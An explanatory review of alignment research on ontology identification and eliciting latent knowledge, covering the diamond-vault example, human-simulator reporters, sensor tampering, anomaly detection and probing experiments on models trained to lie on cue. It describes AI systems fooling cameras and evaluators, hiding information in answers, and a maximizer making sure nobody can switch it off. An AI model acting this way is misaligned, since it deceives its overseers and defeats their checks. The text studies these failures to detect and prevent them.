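The easy answer to Wentworth's question about ghosts is that if there are none, nobody has to make them happy. Demski made the case harder by imagining someone who learns that there are no ghosts, but whose morality centers on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. Pleasing them is this person's reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering their relatives.

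An AI that knew you well might predict how your values would change and act on the new ones. But you might not trust your first reaction, and might want to think for a long time, perhaps with help, about what a good response would be. In that case, accurately predicting your first reaction wouldn't tell the AI what you value. De Blanc's method would still produce a translation, even though you hadn't made up your mind.

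Part of the answer may lie in people's other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that we value many things for their effects, and that an AI could use this to infer one value from another. The value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes. Suppose you burn incense because you think angry ghosts cause illness. Being ill is worth −10 to you, and you believe that incense lowers the risk from 30% to 10%. Its value is then

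(−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.3) = 2

If incense has no effect on illness, that value falls to 0. You still want to be healthy, so the AI can help you with that instead. The calculation doesn't help if you cared about the ghosts for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI should serve wants that depend on false beliefs, as when somebody smokes because they think it is harmless.

Some values also have more than one basis. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but may go on helping the poor, now out of decency or concern for the common good. Somebody who burned incense for the ghosts may also have liked the smell. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is really several problems that need different methods. Replacing atoms with smaller particles makes a model more detailed, but if the goal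 is to find a sister who never existed, the new model contains nothing the goal could refer to.

### Tongues, rats and typical diamonds

Pressman (2022), in *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, distinguishes two kinds of translation: between human concepts and simpler ones, and between human concepts and richer ones. Most examples that beginners meet are of the first kind. For example, a diamond maximizer's goal might be a network that scores how closely a situation resembles examples of making diamonds. The maximizer might just imagine those situations. If it plans further ahead, it might first make sure nobody can switch it off, and then run a simulation of them. Or it might fill the world with whatever diamond look-alikes are easiest to make. Pressman attributes such failures largely to a crude concept of diamond, and expects general progress in AI to solve most of them.

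Translating a goal into a model's concepts is harder when those concepts are richer than ours. Pressman compares it to translating between a rat's world model and a person's. Someone trying to satisfy a rat's liking for sweet things would have to decide whether saccharin counts, and couldn't ask the rat. In 2022 Pressman thought people still faced only the easier problem, because models' concepts lagged behind human ones. A commenter replied that models were probably already close to the point where the harder problem begins.

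In a later essay, Pressman objected that Arbital's account overlooks how animals find nutrients, which is with dedicated organs, such as tongues and noses, that respond to the chemistry of food. A substitute that can replace real sugar or fat is much harder to make than a convincing picture of a feast. Eating also uses up the food, so an animal can't keep collecting the reward from one chocolate bar. A diamond maximizer could start with an organ for detecting diamond and learn its concept of diamond from what that organ registers.

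Pressman admits that this isn't a complete design. Licking a diamond doesn't use it up, so the agent could lick the same one forever. If it ate its diamonds, it would destroy what it was supposed to accumulate. The organ can help the agent learn what diamond is, but something else has to make the agent want more diamonds.

Turner (2022) argues in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* that training an AI to want diamonds doesn't require an exact definition of diamond. In this proposal, the AI first learns roughly the human concept of diamond from large amounts of data about the world. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. This strengthens whatever in the network connects "diamond nearby" with "approach". As the AI becomes more capable, it steers towards typical diamonds without having to settle what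 purity or molecular arrangement counts. Because it wants diamonds, it also tries to preserve that concept when it changes itself.

*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (Soares, 2022) replied that such training could easily produce a mixture of goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner agreed that this was a main way the plan could go wrong, but thought that fairly simple changes to the training would probably prevent it. Turner lists ontological shifts as another open question. If an AI thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it runs on computers spread across a server farm, it is unclear what "near a diamond" would mean to it.

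### Isotopes, simulated diamonds and graphite

These replies work better for some awkward cases than for others.

| | Carbon with extra neutrons | A diamond in a computer simulation | A diamond that is turning into graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's definition | Counts | Doesn't count | Loses score atom by atom |
| A diamond-sensing organ | Depends on what it measures | Can't touch it, but somebody could fake the signal | Its reading changes at some point |
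| A translation from simpler concepts | Somebody has to decide | Doesn't count, if the agent knows which world is which | Follows the bonds, if the old concept included them |
| Typical diamonds | Rarely matters | Depends on what the AI learned | No exact answer halfway |

About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, though the Gemological Institute of America says the proportion can vary even within a single stone. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom and its four neighbours would all have to be carbon-12, which is true of about 0.989⁵, or 95%, of the atoms in a natural diamond. Wrongly excluding carbon-13 would therefore lower the count by only about 5%, but it would give a maximizer a reason to purify its carbon. A sensor could have the same effect by accident. Jewellers test stones by how well they conduct heat, and diamond made of nearly pure carbon-12 conducts it about 50% better than natural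 diamond. An agent that tried to raise that reading would purify its carbon even if its goal didn't mention isotopes.

Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14, but half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The score depends on how long the bonds last, so the agent would still prefer the stable isotopes.

A simulated diamond contains no carbon atoms, so the definition excludes it. The agent whose world model has indivisible atoms excludes all our diamonds for the same reason, so the definition is only as good as the agent's knowledge of which world is the simulation. Defining the goal by an organ's signal works less well, because an agent that wants only that signal could send it to itself, as with the delusion box. Turner answers that an agent judges plans by the concept it has now. Someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't choose to daydream about them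 instead. This works only if the agent already distinguishes having diamonds from seeing them, and its training may have rewarded both equally.

A richer ontology could blur even the distinction between real and simulated diamonds. If physicists discovered that our universe runs on something like a computer, people would presumably still call their diamonds real, but a system that had learned not to count simulated diamonds might no longer count them as real.

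Strong heating in the absence of air turns diamond into graphite, in which each carbon atom is bonded to three others instead of four. The definition handles this well, since a stone loses 40% of its score rate when 40% of its atoms have changed. Oddly, it also counts lonsdaleite, a form of carbon with a different crystal structure, in full, and one in five carbon atoms in neopentane, a gas whose central carbon atom is bonded to four others. Yudkowsky requires only that the highest score should not go to something we wouldn't call diamond, and neopentane meets that condition because only a fifth of its carbon counts.

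Turner avoids the question of when a heated stone stops being a diamond by focusing on typical diamonds, because an agent that just makes a lot of diamonds has little reason to leave any half converted. A maximizer might have a reason to make borderline stones. Suppose its concept scores each one at 0.6, compared with 1 for an ordinary diamond, and each takes half the resources to make. With enough resources for 100 ordinary diamonds, it could make 200 borderline ones and score 120 instead of 100. Turner's plan doesn't aim for a maximizer, and Turner considers a pure one unnatural and extremely hard to produce.

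Borderline cases are also easier to ignore when the agent can choose whether to create them. Chimpanzees already exist, so an AI that cares about persons will treat them in some way, even if nobody has decided whether they count.

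## Getting true reports when the sensors can be fooled

If nobody can write a goal that reliably refers to diamonds, people might still judge a system's plans one by one and approve only those that keep the diamond safe. To do so, they need to know what each plan would lead to, but a camera shows only how things would look. The system may have worked out more than the camera shows. Getting it to report that information truthfully is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem for the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, and illustrated it with a guarded vault.

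### A diamond and a camera

An AI system runs the vault, which has more sensors and actuators than its owner knows how to use. One network, the predictor, takes the latest camera video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that would follow. The system repeats this prediction for many sequences. People rate the predicted videos, another network learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video gets the best rating.

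A predicted video can look perfect because the diamond will be safe, or because a thief will replace it with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The video gets the same rating in each case. A system that can search through more complicated plans is more likely to find one that fools the camera.

To predict that the picture will stay the same after someone puts up a screen, the predictor would normally have to work out that there will be a screen, so the missing information would be somewhere in its activations. *Is ELK enough?* discusses a possible exception, plans that feed every sensor the readings of an untouched vault. It argues that with some reasonable predictors, even a faithful translation of the internal states would say the diamond was in the vault, whether or not it was. Such a predictor could presumably get every reading right by modelling only an untouched vault. Christiano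 and colleagues set aside unclear cases like this and count a wrong answer as a failure only if the predictor clearly had the information for a better one.

The starting proposal is to add a network called the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on scenes they fully understand, such as scenes where a much weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

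### Why two reporters earn the same score

This training could produce two very different reporters: a direct translator or a human simulator. Suppose the predictor and the person each have a world model made of variables linked by cause and effect. A direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. For example, the predictor might store what is at every position in space, while the person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" or "abroad". The translator finds the position that holds the diamond and gives the matching description. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

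| Scene | Could people label it correctly? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames | No | "No" | "Yes" |

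When people label a scene correctly, what they conclude from the video is true, so the two reporters give the same answer. They differ only where the labels would be wrong or missing. The refrigerator's teacher had the same difficulty, because all the teacher's answers were also true if "vials" referred to the display. Predictable mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, just as a grader's mistakes favour a model that follows the grader.

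Training may also find the simulator more easily than the translator. A simulator has to contain the person's way of reasoning, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while a translator has to work with whatever form the predictor's knowledge takes. Counting the people in a room is fairly simple if the predictor models solid objects, but the translation gets longer with each step down to molecules, atoms or fields.

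Better labels help only up to a point. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the result knowing what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while the observers think of three others and see nothing wrong. Training would now penalize a reporter that imitates these observers, but not one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this could always keep up with the predictor while using a similar amount of computing.

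They reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one possible case in which it fails, without asking how likely the case is. They do this because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. Such a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method might still work most of the time.

### Sensors kept in reserve

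A natural response is to install more sensors and keep some out of the planning. People would check these reserve sensors before answering questions about a scene. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that a planner that scores plans using only the ordinary sensors has no incentive to fool the others, so a mismatch between the two sets would be evidence of tampering.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that training could produce a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of every sensor, including the reserve ones, and reports what a person would conclude from them all. It could locate the reserve sensors by noticing them or by inferring their positions from what people have done before, and predicting ten sensors need not be much harder than predicting one. Reserve sensors would still be useful, because this simulator gives a false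 answer only when all the readings together would mislead a person.

Instead of building more sensors, people could ask a model what an imaginary sensor would have shown. In training, though, every description of a sensor is paired with readings from a real one. For a sensor that nobody built, the model might therefore predict what the data file will contain after somebody types in a false entry, rather than what the sensor would have measured. And if the vault's AI tampers with every sensor it finds, the correct prediction for an imaginary sensor may be the tampered reading.

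People could also investigate afterwards, perhaps with an AI's help in building an X-ray machine to check the room. But an AI asked for experiments that expose tampering might propose one that fakes the evidence. Trusting only short experiments might not prevent this when the tampering is thorough, because exposing it could take more steps than faking new evidence. The Alignment Research Center imagines tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. Undoing a 200-step job then takes 10 steps, but undoing a 3,100-step job takes 300, so faking evidence with a new 200-step job would be quicker than revealing the truth.

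### Penalties on how the reporter works

Scores on labelled scenes can't separate the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how they compute their answers. A penalty on complexity should favour the translator when the predictor is small, because specifying the translator only requires saying where each concept is in the predictor, while specifying the simulator requires the person's whole model. When the predictor is large, the penalty favours the simulator. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to specify, and the translator takes one number for every hundred variables in the predictor. The translator then takes only 100,000 numbers if the predictor has 10 million variables, but 100 million if it has 10 billion, which is far more than the simulator.

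Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computing time. A simulator must work through the person's model to answer even one question, whereas a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The penalty fails if the training questions require only easy reasoning, because the simulator can then answer them with a fixed amount of work. But Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

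Developers could also penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor produces the video last. A translator can answer "no" once the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but a simulator needs the rest of the video, in case the fake screen later tears and reveals the theft.

The counterexample is a thief who makes the camera show a safe diamond forever before trying to steal the real one. At the moment of tampering, it is still uncertain whether the theft will succeed, but it is already certain that nobody will notice if it does. A reporter could follow the rule "answer yes as soon as it is clear that the diamond stays or that people will believe it stays". It would finish earlier than an honest reporter, receive a smaller penalty and give a false answer.

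Two further penalties have similar problems. Developers could penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors, as a simulator would because it needs only the video. But a simulator could check that it was connected to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers otherwise. Developers could also compare answers across scenes, and be suspicious of a reporter that mentioned tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering was harder to see. A dishonest reporter would then have to keep its answers consistent under whatever checks people can apply. That might take less work than translating honestly, though Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

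### Rewards for answers that depend on the predictor's state

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes. One group of proposals starts from two scenes that produce identical videos, one with the diamond in place and one with it gone. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both scenes, but the translator can give different ones. So developers could reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

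The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who saw the video would think it 90% likely that the diamond was safe. The reporter could use irrelevant digits in the activations to output "safe" nine times in ten and "stolen" otherwise. Each answer would be believable and would depend on the predictor's state, but not on whether the diamond was safe.

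Rewarding useful answers should be harder to cheat, since random answers are of little use. For example, developers could reward the reporter if its answers let another AI reconstruct the predictor's activations. But the reporter could hide information about the activations in its choice of words. If developers standardised the wording, it could hide the information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could then restrict the questions to the vault, but people can't check some of those answers either, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center considered this counterexample more demanding, because the reporter would need an efficient way to hide information in a consistent story. It awarded prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

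Another winning entry relied on continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until the tenth takes about two milliseconds and is the first to fit between two frames. A translator would report "gone" every time, while a simulator would report "gone" nine times and then "there", although almost nothing has changed. Developers could penalise such jumps, but they would have to measure how similar two scenes are by comparing activations, and similar activations may describe very different scenes. If a predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would barely change the activations, even though they would now describe the diamond as gone instead of there.

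### The normal reason for a picture

Later in 2022 the Center turned to an approach that requires no translation of the predictor's concepts. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to find out why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, and to check whether the same reason applies in each new case. It has three steps:

1. Collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and people are sure that it is really there.
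2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and its inputs, of why it predicts a diamond in those scenes.
3. When it predicts a diamond in a new scene, test whether that explanation accounts for the prediction. If not, raise an alarm.

In a predictor that models physics, the normal explanation for an unchanged picture might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture instead stays the same because someone copied the diamond's appearance. Even a replica that was correct to the last atom would raise the alarm, because atoms normally stay in place when only small disturbances affect them, while the swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement behind. Similarly, after a cleaner moved the first refrigerator's sensor to another refrigerator, the reading was still 5, but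 only because of the other thermostat.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, which can occur on an input that seems perfectly normal. Let f(x) be how strongly the predictor expects a diamond in scene x, and suppose it averages 0.6 over the trusted scenes. If it is 1 in a new scene, x*, the difference to account for is

f(x*) − average of f = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

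If almost none of the 0.4 comes from the things that usually make f vary, such as whether the diamond stays in place, then something new is producing the picture.

The plan's main gap is in its second step. In 2022 the Center had no adequate definition of "explanation", and it expected that finding explanations in a large network would be difficult and perhaps impossible. The plan could also raise false alarms, since a new display case might change why the diamond is visible.

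One of the simple test cases the Center suggested uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and two sensors each watch one cell. In every training example where the far sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the near one, the same glider has passed both. The detector has to recognise a case in which two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, so only the predictor's internal processing can reveal the difference.

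### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

The counterexamples above concern particular proposals, but in June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a general result about training that depends only on what a system does. They use a causal influence diagram, which represents facts, decisions and scores, with arrows showing what affects what. In the vault example, whether the diamond is there affects the camera picture. The picture affects the AI's answer and the evaluator's opinion, which together determine the score. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the score, because the evaluator sees only the camera picture.

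Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, the honest answer is also the truthful one, so it seems reasonable to train for honesty by rewarding correct answers.

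The theorem has four conditions:

1. The score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
3. The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.
4. The training method might produce any system that does perfectly in training.

Under these conditions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator generalized to any kind of evaluator.

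The proof compares two goals, giving the correct answer and giving the evaluator's answer. By the second condition, the same answers satisfy both goals throughout training. A system that always gives the evaluator's answer therefore gets full marks in training, so by the fourth condition the method might produce it. By the third condition, the evaluator is wrong in some situation, and there the system repeats the mistake although it has the information to do better. So a method based only on systems' behaviour in training cannot guarantee an honest system, even with perfect feedback.

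A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If a system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that gets the best possible score is dishonest, because honest answers lose points whenever the evaluator is wrong.

The main theorem depends mostly on its fourth condition. Real training doesn't treat all perfectly performing networks alike, since the starting weights and the method of adjusting them make some far more likely than others. The theorem concerns certainty, not probabilities, so a method that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that inspect activations, because these methods can treat two systems differently even when the systems always give the same answers. Christiano and colleagues considered penalties of this kind, and their counterexamples show that inspecting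 activations doesn't guarantee success either.

The theorem describes an easier problem than the vault in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. If the predictor had no variable for the diamond, it would be harder even to define an honest answer.

### Experiments in which researchers knew the truth

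To test whether a method exposes hidden facts, researchers need cases where they know the facts and can withhold them from the method. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four such datasets. In one, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item in the list. Code for a robber and a protector changes the list, and then three measurements report the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness of any item, and the vault's printed description. In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code has rewritten the shine and description measurements, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

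A model learned to predict the measurements from the program. Researchers then had to turn it into a detector that could tell real diamonds from faked ones. They had 5,000 simple programs whose measurements were always right and 20,000 harder ones whose measurements might be wrong, but they had no correct labels for the harder ones. The other datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | Measurements | How all of them can mislead | Result |
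|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a program | Shine, hardness, printed description | Code substitutes a rock and rewrites the other readings | Four techniques beat simple methods |
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | What an auditor would find | The AI in the story plans to forge a bank website | Three techniques beat simple methods but stay far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Whether an edited text has certain features | Other editing rules add similar features | Two techniques beat simple methods |
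| Computer programs | Whether a function passes its tests | A wrong function happens to pass them all | Simple methods do best, but poorly |

One of the more successful techniques trains a probe to recognise, from the activations, cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that somebody tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The probe may then also recognise successful tampering. The simplest approach, training on cases people understand and hoping the result carries over, sometimes did worse than chance on the stories, rating the faked profits above the real ones.

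Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied models that give wrong answers on cue. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. One such mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 14 = 47.

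The researchers fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's prompts and tried them on Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers the probe had closed:

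share recovered = (probe − untruthful) / (truthful − untruthful)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the scores for untruthful and truthful answers. In a harder test, the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. It recovered 75% of the gap, raising the average score from 0.53 to just under 0.8, compared with 0.87 for truthful answers. The models evidently still represented the right answer in a form that a simple probe could find, even while giving the wrong one. This is encouraging for direct translation, but people could label all these questions, and the models had learned to answer them correctly before learning to answer them wrongly.

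Mallen and colleagues also tested a basic form of anomaly detection. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new pattern differed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. However, every normal example contained the word "Alice", so a detector could have scored well just by flagging examples without that name.

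*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for each role, training the detectors on four of the truthful names and testing them on others. Detection became harder, or at least no easier, on all but one of the datasets compared. The best detector averaged 0.94 on a model from Mistral but 0.79 on Llama 3.1, though it had an advantage over the 2023 detector because it could use unlabelled examples from the test. On Llama, results for questions other than arithmetic were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. No detector worked on every model and task. These detectors look for unusual statistics in the activations rather than a missing explanation, so their failures are weak evidence about whether the Center's more ambitious plan could work.

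Several other studies suggest that models' hidden information is often accessible. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for truthfulness carried over reasonably well to new kinds of question after limited training. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. Natural language autoencoders can also reveal hidden information, though many of their statements are false. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an alternate persona inside the model. This persona can draw on the model's internal states, so no separate network has to decode them.

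*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) aims to use a model's tendency to imitate its evaluator. During training, each prompt describes how easily the evaluator is misled. When the model is used, the prompt describes an evaluator who is never misled, in the hope that the model will give the answer such an evaluator would reward.

The researchers tested this on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The prompt stated this level of suggestibility. The researchers then set the level to zero, a value that had not appeared in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without the level in its prompts. The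 21.6% is an average over nine runs that differed only in their random starting point. In six runs the model learned to follow the stated level, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

The model could presumably add one-digit numbers before this training, so it only had to learn when to say so. The vault would require extrapolating much further, from evaluators who sometimes miss a fake diamond to one who never does.
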